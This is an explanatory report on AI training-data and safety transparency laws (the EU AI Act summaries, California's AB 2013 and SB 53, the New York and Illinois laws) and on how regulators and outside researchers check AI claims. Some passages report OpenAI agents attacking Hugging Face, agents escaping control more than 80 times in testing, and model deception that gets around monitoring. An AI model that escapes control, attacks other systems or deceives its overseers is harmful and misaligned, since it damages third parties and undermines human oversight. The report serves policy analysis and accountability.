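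A privacy authority is in a better position because it can follow up on the summary by demanding more information under data protection law. The developer has to say whether it trained on conversations with its models and whether it used data from its other services, such as email or social media. According to Maynard, OpenAI and Meta answered yes to questions about user data, while the makers of three open models answered no. An authority could ask OpenAI or Meta which users' data went into training and on what legal basis. The summary would not show how much of the data came from users or how the developer removed names and addresses.

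The template gives a little help to a researcher who suspects that a model saw the questions of a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) during training. The date of the most recent data helps because a benchmark first published after that date cannot have been in the training set unless the developer obtained it privately or kept training the model. The names of large public datasets also help, because the researcher can download those datasets and search them for the questions. But a benchmark itself would almost never count as a large dataset, since ten thousand questions of 100 tokens each make only 1 million tokens. And if the list of domains included a big code-hosting site where someone had posted the questions, the researcher still would not know whether the crawler had copied that page. OpenAI could search its own training data for GPT-4 to find such overlaps, but the template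 does not make this search possible for anyone else.

### The first summaries

The duty to publish applied to new models from August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Most leading developers did not comply at first. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models in the EU without meaningful summaries.

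Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) made the first systematic study of these summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They used search engines and AI tools, and checked developers' legal pages and model repositories by hand. By January 2026 they had found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also included a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not claim to follow it. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

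To grade the five documents, the researchers split the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gave a contact address or named its crawlers. One researcher scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second checked the scores. They gave more weight to important questions and combined the scores into two percentages. The first measured transparency, or whether the information was present, clear and consistent. The second measured usefulness, or whether a reader could find, understand and act on the information.

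| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document was missing whole sections. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

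These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, which is not quite the same as compliance or honesty. The researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteered more, so a developer could lose marks for omitting something the law does not require. They also could not check the answers against the training data. The second researcher reviewed the first one's scores instead of grading the documents separately, so the study cannot show how closely two independent graders would agree.

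*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same three researchers, argues that if small teams can publish a good summary, rich companies can too. This is right about the cost of the paperwork, but the small teams had simpler things to report. Bria said that it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, and the makers of Apertus and SmolLM3 did not scrape data themselves or use data from users. OpenAI would have had to describe its crawlers and its use of ChatGPT data while several copyright holders were suing it.

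### Compliance after August 2026

Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, the group behind the study, published an update on 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its powers. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab counted 39 summaries and thought that another 20 models needed one. The typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

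Many developers left out the details that would help a reader most. The template explicitly calls for the top domains, but the Lab found no developer that listed the sites it scraped. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but didn't give the version, so a site owner could not tell which snapshot to search. Mistral did not name its crawlers. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a given date, without saying when it collected the rest. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

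Later that month, the AI Office sent questions about copyright and summaries to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that these companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Office told them to provide detailed summaries. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation. The AI Office was therefore using confidential correspondence to get companies to publish information, and outsiders could see part of the result.

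By 2 December, the Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, contained 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Some of the increase came from new models and better searching. But in early August the Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and by December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The requests may well have contributed to that, although the Commission has not named the recipients.

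All the leading Western developers had now published at least one summary. OpenAI had covered GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic had covered Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI had covered at least some of their recent models. The Lab still listed 46 models without a summary, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. That list is preliminary, and some entries could be wrong. Different versions of a model can share a summary if the contents are identical, so OpenAI might argue that the summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model, also covers Sol.

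Grades for the leading developers remained mediocre. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI scored above a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. Apertus's summary received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

### Why signing the Code made little difference

Wan and colleagues' transparency index, published in December 2025, offers a first comparison of how open companies that signed the Code of Practice and those that refused are about training. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them out of 100. Scores varied widely among signatories, with IBM first on 95, OpenAI on 35 and Mistral on 18. Meta, which had refused to sign, scored 31. xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security, shared last place with Midjourney on 14.

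However, the index cannot show what signing the Code changed, because all 13 models it assessed came out before the Code did. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the flagship model assessed for each company, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4. The scores also depend partly on how much effort each company made, because seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six from what they could find.

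The AI Accountability Lab's grades from December 2026 make a better test, since they concern models released after companies had decided whether to sign.

| Developer and model | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Yes | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Yes | C | D+ |
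| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Safety chapter only | C | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No | C | D+ |

Meta's grades match Anthropic's, and xAI's match Mistral's. Six companies are too few for a statistical comparison, but these grades show no sign that signatories tell the public more about their data.

The contents of the Code explain most of this. Signatories promise to adopt a copyright policy and to complete the Model Documentation Form, which they need not publish. The duty to publish a summary of training data is separate and applies equally to companies that have not signed. The European Commission calls the template the "sole guidance" for that summary in its FAQ. A company can therefore meet every commitment in the Code's transparency chapter by giving officials precise figures, while giving the public a range with no upper limit.

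Open Future took a different view in December 2025, arguing that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had acknowledged the duty to publish when they signed, which made their failure to do so worse. That may be a fair moral criticism, but their signatures gave the public no additional information it could use to hold them to account.

### California's AB 2013

California has its own law on public summaries, AB 2013, passed in September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, including some that developers built before the law existed. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 items that the summary must address:

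1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
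9. how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the data were collected
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data.

California's law requires more than the EU's in some respects. Developers must state whether the data include copyrighted material and identify the sources or owners of the datasets, with no 3% threshold or exception for licensed data. But California provides no template, so developers decide how specific a "high-level" answer should be, and they do not have to name crawlers or list domains. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on her drawings might find a dataset and a collection period worth checking. However, the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

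Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without going to court. Enforcement is less certain in California than in the EU. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general has to sue under the state's general unfair competition law.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. On free speech, he found that the law probably regulates only commercial speech, which states may compel more easily, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. On trade secrets, he accepted that a dataset could be one in principle. But xAI had described the AI industry in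 general and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. Mondaq stresses that this was a ruling on emergency relief, so xAI could still win with better evidence.

xAI appealed. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organisation that is itself suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, filed a brief in support of the law, arguing that such disclosures help reporters do their work, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*. At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges of the Ninth Circuit appeared sceptical of xAI's case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They pointed to their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not ruled by 28 November, so Bernal's decision still stands.

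Meanwhile, xAI has published an EU training-data summary for Grok 4.5. This makes it less plausible that any general description of xAI's training data would reveal its secrets, but it does not settle the American case because the two laws require different disclosures.

### Sources and curation

Will Orr, who researches how people make datasets, has a more basic objection. He argues that a list of a dataset's contents hides the decisions people made in curating it. For instance, two developers could start from the same version of Common Crawl and filter it by different standards of good writing, one keeping a tenth of the pages and the other a hundredth. One might also train its model on the same encyclopaedia five times. Their models would learn from very different material, but both developers would name the same dataset.

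Both laws partly meet this objection. AB 2013 requires a developer to describe how it cleaned its data and why. If a developer used only part of a large public dataset, the EU template covers its general approach to choosing that part. But the template's section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content, and the Commission specifically excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable. Orr is interested in this kind of decision, which is also one that developers most want to hide from rivals. The AI Office can get more information because the Model Documentation Form also covers how the developer selected its data.

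Defenders of composition lists reply that rights holders can still use them. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her book would find a list of sources more useful than a long explanation of how the data was filtered, and she could take the list to a lawyer. But a scientist trying to explain why a model writes badly in Welsh would need that explanation, because he might learn from the summary that the data included Welsh but not that a quality filter had removed most of it.

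The defence works only if the list is specific enough to search. A novelist can't tell whether her book was used if the developer says only that it trained on "publicly available" text.

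## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

AB 2013 gives the public some information about training data. California's other transparency law, SB 53, covers safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers publish most of the required information on their websites. They report privately to the state only about safety incidents and risks from models they use internally, though people sometimes describe the law as one of private reporting.

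### Which developers it covers

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply. A developer that stopped after the first run would have systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

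Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have more duties, and the law's penalty clause applies only to them. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue would have to report a serious incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

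The duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover harms such as hiring bias or copyright infringement, however many people they affect.

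| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Transparency report: summaries of risk assessments | Large developers | The public | Same |
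| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use | Large developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Notice of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

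### What developers publish

A large developer must prominently publish, and comply with, a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights.

The law does not specify how strict the framework must be. An earlier draft, included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. A developer can set itself an easy standard, or lower a demanding one as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

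Every frontier developer has to issue a transparency report when it releases a model, giving seven basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, so the requirement probably created little new paperwork for OpenAI or Anthropic, which already published long ones.

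SB 53 mainly adds legal force. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, and only the attorney general can seek the penalty. These penalties are small by European standards. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, which equals the maximum California penalty for 600 violations.

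### What developers tell the state

The internal-use summaries cover models that a developer runs inside the company, whether or not it later releases them. Cal OES receives a summary rather than the full assessment, so it has to trust the developer's account.

Incident reports are also short. The law requires them to include the date, a plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

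Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

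SB 53's list of reportable incidents is narrow. If spies stole a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the theft to Cal OES. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office.

Employees are another source of information for the state. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company who can deal with it. The listed recipients do not include journalists or outside researchers, so this channel is also confidential.

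### Redaction and secrecy

A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 does not require the developer to send the full version to anyone. Redactions therefore hide text from the state as well as the public until the attorney general has a reason to demand the original, whereas in the EU they affect only the public because the AI Office has the full framework. A California official who suspects that a developer removed an embarrassing test result as a "trade secret" could compare the two versions, but nobody does this routinely.

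The confidential reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies. The Legislature explained in the law that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES must also limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. An incident report about a biological weapon could therefore reach federal specialists. The clause on sharing does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is less clear who outside Cal OES could read an early warning in one.

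From 2027, Cal OES must report annually to the legislature and the governor, giving anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. If Cal OES wrote that developers had reported four incidents, two of them from internal use, readers would know that companies were using the channel, but other developers would learn nothing about how to avoid the same failures. Cal OES may also struggle to add much more detail without identifying a company, because so few companies train models of this size.

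### Architecture and training data

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their models' architecture, parameter count, training data or training method to anyone, whether in the framework, the transparency report, the incident report or the internal-use summary. Developers do not have to state their training compute either, although that number determines whether the law applies. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, because the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

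California and the EU divide information between officials and the public in nearly opposite ways. European officials can obtain a technical file and receive the full safety framework, while the public gets summaries. In California, the public can read the framework itself, apart from any redactions, and officials receive fairly little that the public cannot see. Unlike the AI Office, Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to demand further information or test a model.

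SB 53 is the more useful law for someone who wants to know how a developer decides that a model is safe enough to release. It is much less useful to a scientist who wants to know why the model behaves as it does. She could read that a model passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, but not whether the developer had removed biology papers from the training data or trained the model to refuse dangerous questions. The difference matters because someone might still trick a model trained to refuse into revealing the knowledge.

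### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, shortly after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group based its accusation on a comparison of OpenAI's published framework with what the company did at the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

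OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with "High" cybersecurity capability, including some against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The card describes safeguards against people misusing the model for attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had triggered its own rule and then released the model without the required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

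OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts agreed.

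The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

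The ambiguity might help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements, but not a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct, and an explanation published with the model is weaker evidence of what the rule meant than one published a year earlier. However, the Midas Project could not see the records behind OpenAI's judgement about autonomy, so even if its reading of the rule was right, it could not show from the public documents that the model was dangerous.

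The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or penalty from the complaint had become public by early December 2026.

Outsiders could have made the same comparison without SB 53, since OpenAI already published its framework and system cards. But before the law they could only accuse the company of breaking a promise, and now they can point to a possible violation that the attorney general can take to court. The case also shows a drawback of legally holding developers to frameworks they write themselves, because it is harder to catch a developer breaking a vague one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that the law requires little more of companies than to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

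### The attack on Hugging Face

The summer's most serious known incident was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. Only the category for deceptive models might have applied. To apply it, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, that OpenAI's test was not designed to provoke this, and that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue all three points, but a developer could reasonably conclude that it had no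 duty to report.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor those models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and had opposed a stricter bill that he vetoed in 2024. Critics suspected that OpenAI was also advertising how capable its unreleased models were. Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers.

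The legislature was in the last days of its session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could pass the change in time. Under a wider definition, Cal OES would receive reports of more incidents, but the reports would remain confidential unless the legislature changed that too.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions of the law. The Next Web describes both as stronger than California's and says OpenAI supported them.

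New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state, much as they do in California. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and issue annual reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

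The shorter deadline gets information to officials when it is more likely to help them limit the damage. The new office may matter more in the long run, because an office that supervises developers has more reason to question a report with little detail than an emergency agency that receives one occasionally.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The draft of California's SB 53 in CalMatters would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2030, to assess whether they had substantially complied with their safety protocols. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary exempt from public records requests. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

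An auditor could help with a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the public could read the rule but lacked the internal records needed to check whether OpenAI had followed it. The public benefit of such an audit depends on how much of the auditor's report is published. California's abandoned draft would have given a summary to the attorney general alone.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

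Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued OpenAI mainly over the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

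Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

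OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint made public that OpenAI had told the attorney general it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The disclosure shows that information given to an authority can become public when the authority goes to court, whereas an anonymised annual report would not have named the company.

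The state is suing for public nuisance and breach of the Unfair Competition Law, California's general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It seeks an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The choice of these claims is consistent with the view that the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

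Private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalties, but they can use what developers publish. On 12 November four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack and similar incidents, then turns to the companies' warnings. It quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in a share-offering document filed two days earlier, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

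### Federal attempts at pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News. The California Department of Justice says Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and in August The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked.

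In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed safety principles with Trump, but the principles are voluntary and do not replace state law. OpenAI wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects the best chance of passing one to come in early 2027, when a new Congress meets. SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026.

SB 53 also allows Cal OES to let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's, if the federal rules are at least as strict. A developer that broke the federal rules would still violate SB 53. But those rules need not require any report to California, so Cal OES might first hear of an incident from a federal agency or the press.

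## What open scientific checking does and which parts a regulator can do

Until California sued OpenAI, the number of times the company had lost control of its agents was kept confidentially in a government authority's files. For some purposes this confidentiality does no harm, since an official can notice a mistake in a file and demand a correction without telling anyone else. But scientists do several things with a published result, and an authority is much better placed to do some of them than others.

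### Five kinds of checking

The simplest part of open scientific checking is finding errors in a claim. A checker compares the claim with the evidence and looks for faulty arithmetic, a badly configured test or a conclusion that goes further than the results. The checker needs the claim, the method and the results in reasonable detail. A regulator can do this in private and, unlike a university, can demand a missing record. But its staff is small and looks mainly for breaches of the law.

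Reproducing a result takes more, because a researcher needs the method, usually the code and data, and enough computing power. An authority with access to a model can repeat the developer's tests, but it could repeat the training only with the data and a very large number of chips. It also has to be careful about using the developer's test software, because it might repeat any mistake in it and take the matching score as confirmation.

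Outside researchers ask questions that the developer didn't think of. A doctor, for example, may wonder whether the model gives worse advice to patients who spell badly. To answer such questions, researchers need the weights, the training data or at least the ability to use the model freely, because a report covers only what its authors chose to include. Officials can also ask new questions, but only within their legal mandate, and much of what interests scientists is unrelated to whether a developer broke a rule.

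Scientists also test a result by building on it. If a training method works only on the model a company reported it for, other laboratories will find out when they try it on their own models. To try it, they need a description detailed enough to follow and permission to use the method. Confidential disclosure rules this out, because regulators don't build frontier models and aren't allowed to pass the description to anyone who does.

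Someone also has to check the work of those who evaluate AI models. Readers can judge whether a critic, a testing company or a regulator did good work if they know what it examined, how, and what it concluded. A regulator cannot judge its own work in this way. A court or a state auditor can inspect the regulator's files in confidence, but then the public has to trust the court or the auditor instead.

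### A high score on a safety benchmark

Suppose a developer reports that its new model refused 96% of the 1,000 dangerous requests in a safety benchmark.

If the benchmark is public, a researcher who pays for ordinary access can send the model the same requests the developer used. For a refusal rate of 96% on 1,000 requests, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely separate two runs by more than two points. If she measures 90%, something other than chance is probably responsible for the difference. But she can't tell whether the developer tested another version of the model, gave it extra instructions or counted partial answers as refusals.

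Even if she also gets 96%, the model's score may come from a separate filter. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) judged R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, only moderately safe on its own, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated it much higher when DeepSeek's "risk control system" screened its answers. For other companies' models, they reported the combined performance of model and filter. The difference matters if someone steals or downloads the weights, because the filter does not come with them.

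A customer who tests a model by sending a thousand dangerous requests looks a lot like an attacker, so the developer may close her account. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours to protect outside evaluators who test models in good faith.

An authority that has only the documentation can still learn things that customers can't, including, if the file is complete, who graded the answers, what instructions the model received and how many earlier versions the developer tested. Officials would have good reason to discount the 96% if the developer had tried six configurations and reported the best. But they could not tell from this alone whether the model refuses that often. An honest mistake in the set-up, like the one OpenAI later found in Astra's HealthBench evaluation, might look normal in the documentation.

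An authority that can test the model, as the AI Office can under certain conditions, is in a much stronger position. It can write new dangerous requests that the developer has never seen. It can also ask the developer to turn the filter off and to search the training data for the benchmark's questions. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes one such search, in which DeepSeek removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution. It removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company admits that this method misses paraphrases, so R1 may have seen versions of questions from benchmarks published before 2024.

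If the weights and training data are open, anyone can run the model without its filter and search the data. Full openness is rare, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. Open weights and data also do not show how many worse results a developer threw away, but a regulator can find out by demanding the records.

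| What someone might want to know | Public with paid access | Authority with documentation only | Authority that can test the model | Anyone, with open weights and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score repeat? | Yes, if the questions are public | No | Yes | Yes, if the questions are public |
| Did a separate filter produce it? | Usually impossible to tell | Only from the developer's account | Yes, if it can test without the filter | Yes |
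| Had the model seen the questions? | Only indirect signs, such as a lower score on reworded questions | Only from the developer's account | Yes, if it can get the training data searched | Yes, apart from paraphrases |
| Did the developer discard worse results? | No | Yes, if the file records them | Yes, if it obtains the records | No, unless the developer publishes them |
| Does it also refuse dangerous requests of other kinds? | Yes, within the terms of use | No | Yes | Yes |

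### Twenty outside groups and one authority

A toy calculation shows how much outsiders might add. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a model has a certain flaw, and an authority with confidential access finds it with probability 0.30. Twenty outside groups have full details of the model, and each finds the flaw with probability 0.05. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

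1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The authority and all the outsiders miss the flaw with probability 0.70 × 0.36, so between them they find it with probability 0.75.

If the developer publishes only a few details and each group's chance falls to 0.01, the outsiders' combined chance drops to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18, and the total with the authority drops to 0.43. Doubling the authority's own chance to 0.60 would bring the total back up to only 0.67. Matching the authority's original chance of finding the flaw takes about seven outside groups with full details, or 36 with few details.

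These results depend heavily on independence. Outside groups read the same papers and often use the same testing software, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of all such flaws are of a kind that every outside group overlooks, and that each group finds the other kind with probability 0.10. Its average is still 0.05, but the combined chance falls from 0.64 to

0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20) ≈ 0.44

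How much the authority then adds depends on whether it has the same blind spot.

| What the authority overlooks | Outsiders together | Outsiders and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Its misses have nothing to do with theirs | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| The same kind of flaw as the outsiders | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Only the kind of flaw that the outsiders can find | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The authority's own chance of finding a flaw is 0.30 in every row, but it adds 30 percentage points to the overall chance if it looks where nobody else does and only 4 if it looks where everyone does. A regulator that hires its testers from the same few laboratories and runs their usual tests would probably add closer to 4. Overlap limits outside groups too, since twenty groups that all overlooked exactly the same flaws would be no better than one.

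The calculation also leaves out what people do after finding a flaw. A regulator can order a correction, while an outsider may publish the flaw, report it privately or exploit it.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The best-known case in which outsiders found a serious problem in AI training data involved an open dataset. LAION-5B, made by the non-profit LAION, contained more than five billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION argued when it released the dataset that openness would help people investigate dangers that might otherwise go unnoticed. It had also tried to filter out illegal images.

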